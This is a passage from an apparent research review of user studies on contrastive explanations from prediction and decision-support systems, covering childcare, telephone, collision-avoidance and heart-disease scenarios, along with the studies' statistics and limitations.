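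People preferred the contrastive explanation by 112 choices to 45 for the childcare center and by 117 to 78 for the telephone company. The remaining choices were for both or neither. In some cases the prediction was surprising. In others it matched the background figures, and the only surprise was that some feature had made no difference. These two kinds of case can be compared by combining the published counts for the different types of explanation.

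| Prediction | Preferred contrastive | Preferred basic | Contrastive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the background figures | 207 | 97 | 68% |
| In line with the background figures | 22 | 26 | 46% |

If the choices were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. They were not fully independent, since each person made several choices and the second row comes from very few cases. But Maruf and colleagues report that people valued the contrastive explanations especially when a prediction contradicted their own guess, and were more likely to find the extra information irrelevant when their guess was right.

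Length may partly explain the preference, because the contrastive explanations averaged 60 words and the basic ones 29. It is probably not the whole reason, since people did not prefer every type of contrastive explanation. In Winikoff's study, people preferred the contrastive answers for two decisions even though those answers were shorter than the alternative. The preferred answers in both studies address something a reader might have wondered about.

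These figures give a rough estimate of how much surprise could contribute to a shift. If 10% of easy decisions and 40% of hard ones were surprising, and the shares in the table held for both, the overall preference for contrastive explanations would rise from 48% for easy decisions to 55% for hard ones. The rise would be only seven percentage points, even with four times the rate of surprises, because people often prefer contrastive explanations even when a decision doesn't surprise them.

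People preferred the contrastive explanations in both settings, but only for the childcare center did they also say these explanations helped them understand the program's reasoning better. Their average rating there was 3.61 out of 5, against 3.02 for the other explanations, and they were also more willing to act on the prediction. For the telephone company, ratings of understanding and willingness to act did not differ clearly between the two types of explanation.

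### Four mariners in simple and crowded water

The collision-avoidance study *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* was designed to compare simple and complex decisions. Four experienced mariners, who held or had held certificates as senior deck officers, watched recordings of four encounters, two with one other vessel and two with several. For each encounter, they accepted or declined the route the system proposed.

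The screen compared the proposed route with the original route and with one alternative, such as turning the other way. The system scores each route on seven criteria, including the risk of collision, compliance with the rules at sea, and changes of speed or course. To explain its choice, it gives the criterion on which the proposed route has the largest advantage, such as keeping a greater distance from the other vessel. It leaves out any criteria on which the other route is better, though a supervisor would need to know those too.

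All four mariners accepted the proposed route in both simple encounters. Three declined it in the first crowded encounter, and one declined it in the second. Those three wanted to contact the other vessels and take a route that would break one of the rules. The explanation could not resolve their objection, because none of the seven costs covered what the vessels might agree by radio.

The mariners rated the contrastive explanations well overall, and one said that comparing the routes had helped them decide to accept the proposal in the first crowded encounter. But the mariners were unsure whether the explanations gave them enough information to make their decisions, and their ratings suggested that the explanations added to their workload. The study didn't compare contrastive explanations with any other kind, so high ratings don't mean that the mariners would have preferred them to a full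 account. The researchers add that the tool's novelty may explain some of the enthusiasm.

Four people are also too few to represent mariners. Even if all four had agreed on something, the 95% confidence interval for the share of mariners who agree would run from about 40% to 100%. With only two encounters of each kind, the researchers could not separate the effect of the number of vessels from the effects of other differences between the encounters.

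The mariners' comments on which alternatives to compare may be more useful than their ratings. Three of the four wanted to choose the alternative route themselves. One thought the system should not offer slowing down as an alternative, because mariners rarely do it to avoid a collision. These comments suggest they wanted to ask their own contrastive questions, not just read answers to someone else's. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* does not report whether they wanted this more in the crowded encounters.

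### Choosing a question and then rating the answer

In a second experiment, Maruf and colleagues recorded what people chose to ask and how they rated the answers. The 89 participants imagined being three patients in turn, and a program predicted whether each patient had a high or low risk of heart disease. After a basic explanation, participants had to choose at least three follow-up questions from a list of six types. For each patient, the researchers gave them the goal of understanding, changing, or keeping the prediction.

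For all three goals, the most popular question was which changes would lead to a different prediction. People rated the answer very useful for changing a prediction and also thought well of it for the other two goals, so their ratings matched the question they asked most. In the dispatch experiment, by contrast, the ratings did not follow the questions people selected.

Maruf and colleagues describe this answer as contrastive because it involves a second possible outcome. Lim and Dey, however, would class the question as "how to", so a study that counted only "why" questions as contrastive would leave it out. It is a natural question to ask about one's own health, but a dispatcher can't change a passenger's address to get a different van, and may find "Why not the red van?" more useful.

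The choice of questions varied somewhat with the goal, but each goal belonged to a different patient, so the patients' circumstances could have caused the variation. Two patients had a high predicted risk, while the patient whose goal was to keep the prediction had a low predicted risk. People with that goal still have a reason to ask what would change the prediction, because they need to know what to avoid.
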